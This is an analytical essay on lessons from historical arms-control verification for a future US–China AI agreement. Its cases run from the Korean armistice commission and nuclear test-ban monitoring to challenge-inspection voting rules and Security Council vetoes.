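The Korean armistice created the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission to check compliance with some of its terms. The UN Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland, and the North Korean and Chinese commanders nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. The armistice counted any country as neutral if its combat forces had not fought in Korea, so Poland and Czechoslovakia qualified even though they were Soviet allies.

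The commission had twenty inspection teams, each with at least four officers, half from each pair of countries. Ten teams lived at the ports of entry and ten waited in reserve near Panmunjom, in the demilitarised zone. Either side could ask for a reserve team to investigate a suspected violation elsewhere, and on paper it did not need the other side's agreement. Inspectors could look at weapons closely enough to tell whether they were reinforcements, but had no right to examine secret designs. An AI agreement would similarly need to distinguish between checking compliance and examining secret designs.

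The commission could act whenever equal numbers from each pair were present, but the armistice provided no fifth member or casting vote, so a two-to-two split produced no finding. It reported to a separate military commission of five officers from each side, who were supposed to settle violations by negotiation. The neutral countries could therefore establish facts, but the two adversaries decided what to do about them.

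### What the inspectors were allowed to see

The four countries initially sent 771 people. *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC* (Jonsson, 2006) describes what happened to them. It relies mostly on Swedish, Swiss, American and South Korean accounts, and the Polish and Czechoslovak members might have described it differently.

In North Korea, inspectors had to give two hours' notice, could check only the transports that the authorities had announced, and could not see original documents. At Manpo, on the Chinese border, they checked about four trains a week, and the contents always matched the North Korean figures exactly. In November 1953 some thirty people, including interpreters and liaison officers, inspected the railway station at Sinuiju and found a large number of boxes of apples. A Swedish delegate told the commission that in the North its teams had "seen and heard nothing".

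The UN Command suspected that North Korea was bringing in fighter aircraft by other routes. On 12 October 1953 it asked for a reserve team to inspect the airfield at Uiju, where it believed crated jets had arrived since the armistice. The Polish and Czechoslovak members first refused to send anyone, arguing that a side could decline such a visit. The team eventually went and found no crates, but there were fighters at the base. The Swiss member asked for the flight log to find out whether they had been there during the war, and the base commander refused to provide it. The Czechoslovak members proposed a joint report stating that the aircraft had been there all along, but the Swedes and Swiss would not sign it, so the commission reported nothing.

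The commission had already failed to agree on the findings of an investigation into the other side. In August 1953 the North Korean and Chinese commanders complained that the UN Command was obstructing North Korean Red Cross workers in prisoner-of-war camps in the South, and a team with officers from all four member countries investigated the complaint.

Inspection worked better in the South at first. According to a Swedish military history, the southern side reported quickly and probably fairly, although the head of the Swedish delegation found its paperwork on weapons careless. In April 1954 the UN Command began imposing restrictions much like the North's and stopped showing inspectors original documents. South Korea's government had never regarded the commission as neutral. Around New Year 1955, the country's police chief advised the Polish and Czechoslovak members to leave because he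 could not guarantee their safety.

On 31 May 1956 the UN Command announced it was suspending the commission's inspections in the South. It blamed northern violations and the conduct of the Polish and Czechoslovak members, and did not mention its own restrictions. It also pointed out that it had filed 1,969 reports on incoming weapons, while the North had filed 162, none of them on aircraft. The commission agreed to withdraw its teams from both halves of the country, and they were all back at Panmunjom by 12 June. The withdrawal was supposed to be provisional, but the teams never resumed inspections.

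A year later, in May 1957, the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, said that the United States would bring atomic warheads to South Korea. On 21 June the UN Command announced at a meeting that it was suspending the weapons clause, paragraph 13(d), until the military balance was restored. This breached the armistice, which allowed changes only by mutual agreement. Although no inspection was needed to detect the breach, the commission still could not agree on a response. Poland and Czechoslovakia wanted to condemn it. Sweden and Switzerland replied that the matter lay outside the commission's mandate, a defensible reading that also suited the UN Command, which had nominated them.

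### What remains of the commission

Both sides came to value the commission more after it could no longer inspect them. South Korea's military leadership thanked the Swedes in July 1957, and North Korean and Chinese officers said privately that the commission was the only thing preventing another war. Jonsson concludes that its presence helped keep the peace. That is possible but hard to test, since large armies on both sides of the line also discouraged an attack.

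In April 1993, after Czechoslovakia had split, North Korea dissolved the Czechoslovak delegation. It forced the Polish one out in March 1995, and two months later barred the Swedes and Swiss from the northern part of the conference area without special permission. North Korea had tolerated the Czechoslovak and Polish delegations for forty years because they took its side. It removed them after communism ended in their countries and they stopped doing so.

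Sweden and Switzerland still have delegations at Panmunjom, and Polish delegates travel through South Korea to attend meetings. According to *Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission*, a page on a website about Korean medals, the commission monitors troop levels in the South and the large annual American–South Korean exercises. Its members may interview North Koreans who arrive in the South, to find out whether they want to go home, and occasionally join the UN Command's investigations. The commission used to open the northern door of its hut to signal that a new report was ready for collection, but stopped in 2014 because North Korea found this offensive. Neutral officers therefore now observe only one of the two adversaries, with its consent.

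### Why the commission failed

The reports are missing because two members would not find against the North, and the armistice gave nobody the power to break a tie. Deadlock was almost inevitable because each side chose half the commission and had strong reason to choose friendly states.

Even impartial members would have depended on their hosts. A Swiss officer at Uiju was refused the flight log, and four Swiss officers would have been refused it too. The hosts decided which trains the teams saw, and supplied transport and communications to the Swedes and Swiss. Five fixed ports on each side were also far too few, because a government that wanted to smuggle in aircraft could use another railway line. Sven Grafström, the first head of the Swedish delegation, thought that effective control would take about a hundred inspection points.

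Better access for inspectors would not have saved the limits on troops and weapons, because the parties no longer wanted them. Northern forces grew throughout 1954 and 1955. In January 1955 the UN commander proposed abolishing the commission and the limits, and the US Army supported him. The UN Command argued that the limits held back only the side that obeyed them. If so, poor inspection helped to destroy them. But the United States also wanted to station nuclear-capable weapons in Korea for their own sake. Jonsson reports that American officials found it difficult to prove the northern violations they complained about. Good inspectors could have supplied the proof, but that might have given Washington a better excuse to rearm without persuading either side to stop.

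The inspections therefore probably ended because the parties lost interest, while the partisan members and the obstruction explain why they achieved so little in their last three years. An AI limit would face the same risk if it fell behind the technology. Once both governments thought a limit on training runs was obsolete, neutral inspectors would be checking a rule that neither government intended to keep.

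### India's casting vote in Indochina

The Geneva agreements of 1954, which ended France's war in Indochina, dealt with tied votes by setting up three-member supervisory commissions. Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia each had one, made up of India, Canada and Poland, with India in the chair. Canada was a Western ally and Poland a Soviet one, so India often had the deciding vote. The commission in Vietnam could settle most questions by majority, but decisions about violations that might restart the war had to be unanimous.

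This arrangement produced findings of a kind that the Korean commission never did. In a special report of June 1962, India and Canada found that North Vietnam had sent armed men and supplies into the South to attack its government, and that South Vietnam had accepted American military aid that the agreement did not allow. Poland dissented. Neither side changed course, and American combat units arrived less than three years later. The casting vote had prevented deadlock, but it could not make either side comply. It also let India decide every contested finding, although India had its own relations with Washington, Moscow and Beijing to protect.

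### The offer of 1986

In the 1980s Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania urged the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing nuclear weapons, and offered to help verify a halt before the two powers had agreed to one. None of the six had a nuclear arsenal, although India had tested a device in 1974. Greece was not neutral, since it belonged to NATO. The Soviet Union had suspended its tests in August 1985. In March 1986, replying to a message from the six leaders, it agreed to hold off until the next American test, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Extend A-Test Ban*. The White House said that it would soon need to test again.

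On 7 August 1986, at Ixtapa, Mexico, the six leaders published a plan for monitoring a joint moratorium. The plan appears in the United Nations' *Lettre datée du 14 août 1986, adressée au Secrétaire général* (1986). The six would help place five to eight linked seismic stations around each of the three test sites in recent use: Nevada, Semipalatinsk in Soviet Kazakhstan, and the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. The stations could detect explosions of a few kilotons, or even a few tons. All eight governments would receive the data, and analysts could work on them jointly. Because an earthquake near a test site might look like a test, the six also offered to take part in on-site inspections, and to inspect large chemical explosions.

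Either power might have tested elsewhere, so the plan also covered the rest of both countries. There, the six countries proposed to start by placing observers in 20 to 30 existing seismic stations in each power's territory. The observers would make sure that the host's staff used the instruments properly and reported all the readings. Both parts of the plan would run for an initial year while experts designed a permanent system.

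The plan avoided several of the Korean mistakes. The six countries had volunteered, so neither power could count half of them as its own nominees. The raw data would have gone to everyone, so the evidence would have been available even if the six disagreed. Violations would also have been easier to detect, because an underground explosion can be detected from much farther away than a crated aircraft.

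The six countries' monitoring plan was never tried. On 18 August the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, extended his moratorium to the end of the year, mentioned the six countries' appeal, and said that he had no objection to international verification. The English text is in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's folder *USSR*. According to an American government analysis in the same folder, Gorbachev was mainly addressing Western critics of President Ronald Reagan's policy. Asked about the six countries' call for a test halt, Reagan said that a moratorium was not in American interests, because deterrence depended on nuclear weapons and therefore on testing them. The White House released the interview the day after the speech, and it is reprinted in German with Gorbatschow's (1986) *Dritte Verlängerung des einseitigen Atomtest-Moratoriums der UdSSR*. Reagan objected to the moratorium itself,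 so a better monitoring plan would not have answered his objection. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, and the two powers never had a joint moratorium for the six countries to monitor.

### The seismic stations in Kazakhstan

A private American group got further than the six governments. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental and arms control group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around the main test site in each country. By late summer American scientists were taking measurements at three places near the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger 1987) explains that American and Soviet staff would run the stations together. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) put the first year's cost at $2.4 million and described NRDC as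 an "honest broker" between the two governments.

These scientists were not neutral in the Korean sense, since they were citizens of one of the two rivals, but they were independent of its government, and the Reagan administration was cool towards the project. Both governments restricted the project. Physics Today's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Agreements Yield New Seismic Data* (1987) reports that the United States would not give Soviet scientists visas to work on the Nevada stations unless they also watched a demonstration of an American method for measuring explosions. Moscow refused, and the United States let the scientists in for one week, long enough to propose sites. When the Soviet Union resumed testing, it ordered the Americans in Kazakhstan to switch off their instruments during each test. It argued that the project was meant to verify a ban, not to measure Soviet weapons. As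 a side effect, the order gave outsiders official notice of Soviet tests for the first time.

In September 1987 Soviet engineers set off two 10-ton chemical explosions and one of 20 tons near the test site, and all three stations picked them up clearly. Charles Archambeau, who led the project's seismic research, calculated that instruments more than 1,000 kilometres away could detect even a one-kiloton nuclear test muffled by an underground cavern. Archambeau had an interest in the project's success, but the explosions were of known size and both sides had the recordings. Under a new agreement of June 1987, the Soviet side was to allow five stations at that distance to record its tests. Physics Today suggests that the project may have helped bring about new talks on testing between the two governments that autumn.

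A small team of good scientists could therefore get better evidence in one year than the Korean commission got in three, although the team worked only where and when each host allowed.

### Which states both powers could accept

If Washington and Beijing each named half of an AI inspection commission, they would probably repeat the Korean result. Requiring both to approve every member instead could leave very few eligible countries. In a hypothetical example, each power rejects 12 of 20 candidate countries. About three would remain if their objections were unrelated, and possibly none if each mainly rejected the other's friends.

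Few proposals for AI verification discuss neutral inspecting states, and the best-known ones do not appear to name candidates. Belfield thinks his international AI agency would more likely consist of American allies without China. His reasons include the general antagonism between the United States and China, China's objections to American export controls on chips, and Western fears of Chinese espionage. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the two countries each run an independent verification effort.

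The historical candidates have also become less suitable. Sweden joined NATO in 2024. India has a disputed border with China and closer military ties with the United States than it had in 1954. Switzerland is still formally neutral but trades heavily with both powers. Brazil sells more to China than to any other country, but it is party to the Rio Treaty of 1947, a mutual defence pact that includes the United States. China might accept Brazil more readily than Switzerland, while the United States might prefer Switzerland. A commission that included Brazil, Switzerland and a member that neither power had proposed would resemble the Indochina commission more than the Korean one, and could at least reach a majority.

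Trade and close diplomatic relations with both powers might even help a neutral inspector, because a country with something to lose on both sides has a reason not to give in to either. In the 1950s the United States pressed Sweden and Switzerland to leave the Korean commission. Both thought the commission had become useless, but they refused to leave on American terms because they did not want to damage their relations with China and the Soviet Union.

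### What the inspectors would have to know

Officers in Korea had to recognise and count tanks, but the tasks that Wasil and colleagues describe for AI inspectors are harder. Inspectors might read activity logs and training records, and compare the identifiers of individual chips with a declared inventory. At chip factories, they could identify the manufacturing machines to learn what kinds of chip the plant could make, and sample chips partway through production to check for the required monitoring features.

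*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that governments may spend billions of dollars on evading verification. Few neutral countries could match that budget, and AI experts without ties to either power are scarce. Sweden and India had no such shortage of seismologists in 1986, because scientists study earthquakes all over the world.

The 1986 plan for existing seismic stations suggests a more modest job for neutral states. American and Chinese engineers could design the monitoring equipment together, and neutral observers could stay in the data centres to check that nobody tampered with it and that it reported everything. Wasil and colleagues mention this kind of continuous presence as a supplement to periodic inspections. Watching seals and cables takes less expertise than detecting a disguised training run, although the observers would still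 have to recognise a clever modification.

Inspection by neutral countries would take a lot of people. Covering one post around the clock requires about five staff, allowing for shifts, weekends and holidays. If the agreement covered 300 data centres and kept two observers in each, the neutral countries would need about 3,000 people, roughly four times as many as the four countries first sent to Korea. Sweden, whose delegation there began with 75 members, complained at the United Nations in 1954 that an open-ended mission was a heavy burden for a small country. Cameras and remote sensors could reduce the number considerably. The United States and China could split the bill equally, as the two sides in Korea did, so that neither could claim to be paying for the result.

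### Dependence on American or Chinese technology

A neutral country in 1953 could inspect a railway station without buying anything from either side. An AI inspector would need computers, and almost any country that supplied inspectors would rely on American or Chinese chips and cloud services. Both powers could use this reliance to apply pressure. In January 2025 the United States published a rule that would have capped exports of advanced chips to most countries, including Switzerland, but withdrew it that May. A Swiss government expecting another such rule might hesitate to approve a report that embarrassed Washington. A country whose telecommunications depended on Chinese equipment could have similar worries about Beijing.

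Spying is the other problem. If the inspectors stored Chinese training records with an American cloud company, Beijing would assume that American intelligence could read them, and Washington would assume the same of records on a Chinese service. The inspectors could avoid this suspicion by keeping their files on their own offline computers, in a building that both powers had examined. Most of their work (inventories, logs, photographs of seals) would need only ordinary computers.

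To repeat part of a training run, the inspectors would need advanced chips, which they would have to buy from one of the parties or its suppliers. They could buy some from each and run the same check on both. Different chips round their calculations differently, so the results would agree only approximately. But a large discrepancy would show that something was wrong with one of the machines, and neither power could easily have rigged both.

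## Whether the accused party can block an inspection

The dispute over the airfield at Uiju showed that a right to inspect suspected sites is of little use if the accused party can obstruct the visit. An AI agreement would need a clear rule about refusals. The rule would matter mainly for hidden data centres, since inspectors would visit declared ones on a routine schedule.

### Five rules applied to one building

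Suppose American satellites photograph a building in Inner Mongolia with its own substation and heavy cooling equipment, and China has not declared it as a data centre. Whether inspectors get inside depends on which treaty the agreement copies.

An agreement copied from New START would give the United States no right to inspect a building that China had never declared. Washington could only raise the matter in a consultative commission. Article XI of New START let each side inspect listed bases and facilities, and some formerly declared ones, to confirm the other's declarations. These inspections required no vote. The inspectors named a site within four hours of landing, and the host had to take them there within 24 hours of that deadline. The host could reject an individual inspector only on narrow grounds, such as a criminal charge. The treaty also let a party temporarily exempt a site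 in exceptional circumstances. Negotiators expected such exemptions to be rare, but in August 2022 Russia exempted all its sites at once.

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention makes it far harder for the accused party to block an inspection. A member can name any location in another member's territory, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council, or 31 members, vote against it within 12 hours. Neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. If the United States accused China and both had seats, 39 governments could vote, and the inspection would proceed if at least nine of them supported it, abstained or missed the meeting. China could still negotiate over what the inspectors saw, and could keep them out of the site for up to 108 hours after they entered the country, which would give an operator time to delete many logs.

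The nuclear test-ban treaty, reproduced in a schedule to Canada's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Implementation Act* (1998), requires the accuser to win the vote. At least 30 of the council's 51 members must approve an inspection within 96 hours. Again neither party votes, so the United States would need 30 of the other 49, and an abstention would have the same effect as a vote against. China would have 72 hours to explain the evidence. If the council approved, inspectors would arrive within six days of the request and could stay for 60 days, although a majority of the council could end the inspection after their first progress report.

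The IAEA could not demand a special inspection of an undeclared site in China, which is a recognised nuclear-weapon state. If China had accepted the rules that apply to non-nuclear-weapon states, the agency would first seek its agreement. If China refused, the 35-member Board of Governors could decide that access was essential and urgent, and call on China to provide it. The Board decides by a majority of those voting, so abstentions do not count. China would probably have a seat on the Board and could vote on the decision.

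Under the 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues, the two-member council would decide by consensus, so China could veto an inspection of its own building. If China agreed to the inspection, it would have to open the site within 24 hours, and foreign officials could search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. China could still block the visit by refusing to approve the inspectors. The draft caps these inspections at 20 a year in each member's territory.

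| Rule | What the accuser needs | What the accused needs to stop the inspection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New START | No right to inspect an undeclared site | Nothing |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 9 of the other 39 council members not to object | 31 of the other 39 to object |
| Test-ban treaty | 30 of the other 49 in favour | 20 of the other 49 to object or abstain |
| IAEA special inspection | The accused's consent, or more Board votes for than against | At least as many votes against as for |
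| 2025 draft agreement | Agreement of both the United States and China | Its own veto, if it is one of the two |

*The vote counts assume that the accuser and the accused both have seats.*

Abstentions make a large difference. Suppose that 40% of the other governments supported the American request, 20% opposed it and 40% abstained. Under the chemical weapons rule, about eight governments would object, far short of the 31 needed to block the inspection, so it would go ahead. The IAEA Board would approve it by about 14 votes to 8. Under the test-ban rule, it would get about 20 votes and fail. Widespread abstention is realistic. Only 54% of the IAEA Board's members voted for the 2025 finding against Iran, which is less than the 59% the test-ban treaty requires.

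### If China or a third state makes the accusation

Under the same rules, China would find it harder to get an inspection of a similar building in Texas, because the test-ban treaty gives North America and Western Europe ten council seats, including, presumably, one for the United States. If the other nine governments always sided with Washington, the United States would need 21 of the remaining 40 votes to inspect a Chinese site, while China would need 30 of those 40 to inspect an American one.

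To block an inspection under the chemical weapons rule, the United States would have to find 31 governments willing to object, which is more than its allies could supply. It could also refuse under a 1998 US law that lets the president deny any inspection under the convention that may threaten national security. The convention contains no such exception, so a refusal would be a breach, but it would still keep the inspectors out.

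Brazil, as the accuser, would have no rights under a copy of New START, because it would not be a party. Under the chemical weapons and test-ban rules, it would have the same right as a great power to request an inspection. The test-ban treaty also has a shared monitoring network, so Brazil would not need its own satellites. However, according to the treaty text published by the CTBTO, the council can punish an abusive request by suspending a government's right to make more or its right to sit on the council.

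Under the draft agreement, Brazil could ask for an inspection in China, but the United States and China would both have to approve it. China could refuse, and so could the United States if it wanted to avoid a quarrel before a summit. Either country could also protect its friends, because the same veto would cover a request to inspect a data centre in Japan or Pakistan.

### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

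No government has used the chemical weapons rule in the 29 years since the convention took effect. The voting threshold heavily favours the accuser, so it cannot be the reason.

The accuser's main risk is an unsuccessful search. Suppose a government is 80% sure that a site contains weapons, and that inspectors have a 50% chance of finding them if they are there. The search would find nothing 60% of the time, and the accused could then point to an official report in its favour. The accuser would also have revealed some of its evidence, and the accused might request an inspection in return. Asking questions privately, or making an accusation without requesting an inspection, is less risky. The United States has accused another member of breaking the convention without requesting an inspection, and Cuba has done the same to the United States over the US base at Guantánamo Bay. The longer governments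 go without using the right to request an inspection, the more hostile the first request will look, and officials and analysts have worried that the right will stop deterring anyone.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame great-power patrons for the lack of challenges, but this only partly explains the case of Syria, which had Russia's support. A week after a chemical attack at Douma on 7 April 2018, a coalition led by the United States bombed Syrian sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested an inspection instead. Fear of offending Russia can hardly explain why the United States chose to bomb Syria rather than request an inspection. It may have expected Syria and Russia to obstruct inspectors, or wanted a response that would deter further attacks.

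Members of the convention pressured Syria in other ways, including by suspending its voting rights, which they restored in July 2026 after a change of government, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). That September, the new government was working with inspectors to destroy chemical weapons that its predecessor had never declared, Hammoud (2026) reports for the Syrian state news agency in *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability*. The inspectors confirmed the destruction of at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such work since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). The old government had therefore kept undeclared weapons even though any member could have demanded a search. A search might still have missed them, because the accuser would have had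 to name the right place.

Governments are much more willing to inspect when a visit does not imply an accusation. The United States and Russia used their full quota of New START inspections in 2011, according to the U.S. State Department. If an AI agreement allowed, say, five visits a year to undeclared sites without explanation, Washington could use one on the building in Inner Mongolia and four on buildings it did not suspect. Beijing could not then easily tell which building a source had reported.

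### Inspections triggered by computing data

With the automatic triggers that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose, no government would have to make the accusation. This would especially help third states, which have the most to fear from accusing a great power. It might not help with the building in Inner Mongolia, because an undeclared site would send the inspectorate no readings and China could alter the grid data that might reveal it.

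The proposal does not specify a threshold or a tolerable rate of false alarms. It leaves the calibration to later work, and whether the idea is practical could depend on the result. Suppose an inspectorate checks the readings from 500 data centres in one country every month, or 6,000 checks a year. If 1% of checks on honest sites set off an alarm, inspectors would make about 60 needless visits a year, three times the total the 2025 draft would allow. Cutting the number to five would require a false-alarm rate of about one in 1,200.

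A stricter threshold would also miss more cheating. If the readings from honest and cheating sites followed two bell curves three standard deviations apart, the threshold that leads to 60 needless visits would catch 75% of cheating sites in a given month, and the one that leads to five would catch 44%. The real curves might be closer together, because a cheating operator would try to make its readings look ordinary.

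Someone would also have to set the threshold for an inspection. If the United States and China negotiated it, both would have a reason to set it so high that it rarely triggered one. If the inspectorate's staff set it, officials whom neither power controlled would decide when each had to open its data centres. Publishing the threshold would show a cheating operator how much it could get away with, but if the staff kept it secret, an accused government could claim that they had moved it. The staff could reduce both problems by publishing the formula and choosing some sites at random, with a higher chance for sites with unusual readings.

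The test-ban treaty suggests that great powers would resist automatic inspections. Its monitoring network operates whether or not anyone has complained, so the negotiators could have let a strong enough signal trigger an inspection. Instead, they required a government to request one and a council to approve it. Acronym's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) describes deals among the five recognised nuclear powers on significant aspects of verification. In one of these, the United States and China agreed that an inspection would need 30 votes, four more than the simple majority in the chairman's draft, to which China had objected. Since China objected to a simple majority then, it is unlikely to accept inspections without any vote now. Trump's opposition to global rules makes American acceptance doubtful too. Both countries might more easily accept a system in which an alarm obliged them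 to answer a question within 72 hours and any inspection was decided on later.

### The case for letting the accused refuse

A veto is most useful to a cheating government when other governments most need an inspection, but an honest government may also want a veto. The United States and China both use data centres for intelligence and military work, and neither could know in advance which buildings the other would ask to inspect. Scher and colleagues want their design to give each country the assurance it needs while limiting its autonomy as little as possible.

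A right to refuse may also keep a government in the agreement. A month after the IAEA requested a special inspection, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. New START let either side withdraw with three months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. If China could lawfully refuse an inspection of one building, it might continue to report its chips and admit inspectors everywhere else.

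The drawback of a veto is that a lawful refusal is weak evidence of a violation. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that the building in Inner Mongolia breaks the agreement, and that China would refuse an inspection 95% of the time if it were guilty. With a veto, China might also refuse 40% of the time when innocent, to protect some unrelated secret. A refusal would then raise the American estimate to only 21%. If refusing were a breach, China might refuse only 5% of the time when innocent, and a refusal would raise the estimate to 68%.

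With the payoffs used earlier, an agreement stops being worth keeping once the chance of cheating passes 20%. At 21% Washington might wait for more evidence, but at 68% it almost certainly would not. So a refusal is clearer evidence of cheating when the accused government has no veto, but it also does much more damage if that government is innocent.

Other protections could make innocent refusals rarer. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets the host shield sensitive equipment unrelated to chemical weapons. Under New START, the host could cover a missile's warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. A data-centre operator could likewise turn off its screens while inspectors counted racks and read power meters. This would conceal what the computers were doing, but would not protect a site whose existence was secret.

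A treaty could also limit each power to, say, two refusals a year. An innocent government would probably save them for its most sensitive sites, but a cheating one with a single hidden data centre would need only one. The treaty would therefore have to bar a government from refusing inspection of the same building two years in a row. Even then, the data centre could run for a year before it was inspected, which is long enough to train a prohibited model.

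## Whether referral to the Security Council can work against a member with a veto

If China refused the inspection in Inner Mongolia, or inspectors found a prohibited training run there, the last step for an inspectorate built on existing models would be to report the case to the UN Security Council. China is one of the Council's five permanent members, along with the United States, Russia, Britain and France, and any of the five can defeat a resolution by voting against it.

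When the IAEA's Board refers a violator to the Security Council, it may also ask the agency's members to suspend that state's rights. Under Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the conference of all members can restrict a violator's rights, and must bring cases "of particular gravity" to the Council and the General Assembly. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Its Article VI lets any member take a complaint, with its evidence, straight to the Council, and obliges members to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. None of these rules obliges the Council to act, and an AI agreement could not either, because the Council takes its powers from the UN Charter.

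### Where the veto applies

Beijing could not stop the Council from discussing the case, because setting the agenda is a procedural matter that needs nine of the fifteen votes and allows no veto. In March 2026, Russia and China tried to prevent a meeting about sanctions on Iran and lost by 11 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* by Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's work.

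Sanctions come under Chapter VII of the Charter, which deals with threats to peace, and a permanent member may veto them even if it is the accused. An investigation would normally come under Chapter VI, on the peaceful settlement of disputes. The veto applies there too, but under Article 27(3), "a party to a dispute shall abstain from voting" in Chapter VI decisions. This was a compromise between the United States and Britain, which wanted parties to a dispute to abstain under Chapter VII as well, and the Soviet Union, which opposed any limit on the veto.

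The duty to abstain would help an inspectorate if governments observed it, but they have ignored it for decades. Under this rule, if the United States accused China, both would have to abstain, and the Council could order an investigation with nine votes from the other thirteen members. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2014) counts only six members that ever abstained because of the rule, most recently Argentina in 1960. The only permanent members among them, Britain and France, did so in the 1940s. On 25 February 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution deploring its invasion of Ukraine. Norway objected that Russia should have abstained, but only after the vote, and a Council president had said in 1976 that such objections must come before the vote.

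The invasion renewed lawyers' interest in the rule, and *Revitalizing the obligatory abstention rule in the UN Security Council* (Kato, 2025) examines how to bring it back. The rule is probably still valid law, since governments have kept citing it. But to apply it, the Council would first have to decide that a dispute existed and that China was a party, and the permanent members claim a veto over that preliminary decision as well. Even if China abstained, Russia could veto the investigation on China's behalf, because Russia would not be a party to the dispute. Britain or France could do the same for the United States.

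### The Council's record

| Date | Proposal | For, against, abstaining | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 May 1993 | Call on North Korea to meet its nuclear obligations | 13, 0, 2 | Adopted |
| 24 October 2017 | Extend the investigation of chemical attacks in Syria | 11, 2, 2 | Vetoed by Russia |
| 16 November 2017 | Extend the same investigation | 11, 2, 2 | Vetoed by Russia |
| 17 November 2017 | Extend it for 30 days | 12, 2, 1 | Vetoed by Russia |
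| 2 November 2022 | Investigate Russia's biological weapons complaint | 2, 3, 10 | Rejected |
| 28 March 2024 | Extend the panel monitoring sanctions on North Korea | 13, 1, 1 | Vetoed by Russia |
| 19 September 2025 | Continue Iran's relief from sanctions | 4, 9, 2 | Rejected, so sanctions returned |
| 17 September 2026 | Extend the panel monitoring sanctions on Iran | 11, 2, 2 | Vetoed by Russia and China |

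China voted against the IAEA Board's finding on North Korea in April 1993, but abstained a month later on a Security Council resolution that imposed no penalty. North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 11 June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. Direct talks with the United States preceded the suspension and probably did more to bring it about than the Council did. The Council did not impose sanctions until after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

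The IAEA Board has twice used the same procedure to report Iran to the Security Council, and the results depended heavily on the permanent members. In February 2006 Russia and China voted for the report, and the Council later imposed several rounds of sanctions. On 9 September 2026, almost fifteen months after finding Iran in non-compliance, the Board reported it again by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions, and Russia and China voted against. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) called action by the Council unlikely, and eight days later the two countries vetoed the panel of experts that was supposed to monitor existing sanctions.

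Russia also turned against an investigation that it had helped to create. In August 2015 the Council unanimously set up a joint investigation with the OPCW to name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, which the OPCW's own inspectors had no mandate to do. The investigators blamed the Syrian government, Russia's ally, for four attacks and the Islamic State group for two. Russia first vetoed an extension of the investigation's mandate two days before the investigators published their finding that Syria had used sarin at Khan Shaykhun, saying that the Council should read the report first. It later objected that the investigators had never visited the town. They had not, because they judged the visit too dangerous. The investigation ended in November 2017.

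The vetoes of 2024 and 2026 left the sanctions on North Korea and Iran in force but removed the experts who would have reported breaches. *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes an American diplomat as saying that the Iran panel's experts "would have shined the light" on forbidden cooperation between Iran and its partners. After the North Korea panel closed, eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, formed their own monitoring team, and the Associated Press mentions a similar team as a possibility for Iran. Such a team can publish its findings, but all its members are governments friendly to one side.

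If the Security Council had to renew an AI inspectorate's mandate, the US or China could close the inspectorate by vetoing the renewal. A treaty can avoid this by giving the inspectorate a permanent mandate, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did for the OPCW.

Russia's complaint against the United States in October 2022 is the only one any country has lodged under Article VI of the Biological Weapons Convention. Russia alleged that Washington was supporting biological weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories, and proposed that a commission of all fifteen Council members investigate within four weeks. Only China joined Russia in voting for the proposal. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the ten elected members abstained, several of them because Russia had not produced credible evidence. The proposal received two of the nine votes it needed, so it would have failed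 without any veto. The case is weak evidence of how the Council would treat a well-supported complaint, but the United States did vote on an investigation of itself.

### Iran's snapback

The negotiators of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal expected that Russia or China might one day veto new sanctions, so they designed a process in which a veto could not block sanctions from returning. Security Council resolution 2231 lifted the existing sanctions but let any participant in the deal report "significant non-performance" by Iran. The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution continuing the relief. If that resolution failed, whether through a veto or a lack of votes, the old sanctions would "snap back".

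The United States tried to trigger the snapback in August 2020, two years after it left the deal. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members objected, mostly because they no longer regarded the United States as a participant, and the Council took no action. France, Germany and Britain, which had stayed in the deal, triggered the snapback on 28 August 2025. Three weeks later, the resolution to continue the sanctions relief got four votes, from Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. Russia and China then proposed extending resolution 2231 by six months to allow more time for diplomacy, and lost by the same margin. The sanctions returned on 27 September.

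Russia and China rejected the result. Russia called the three European governments "chronic violators" of the deal, with no right to invoke its terms, while China blamed the crisis on the American withdrawal in 2018. Both hold that resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and that the sanctions ended with it. Britain replied that the resolution's trigger required only a notification from a participant. This reading fits the text better, but the American attempt to use the trigger in 2020 had already shown that governments could dispute who was entitled to do so. After the extension failed, a Russian diplomat told the Council, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*.

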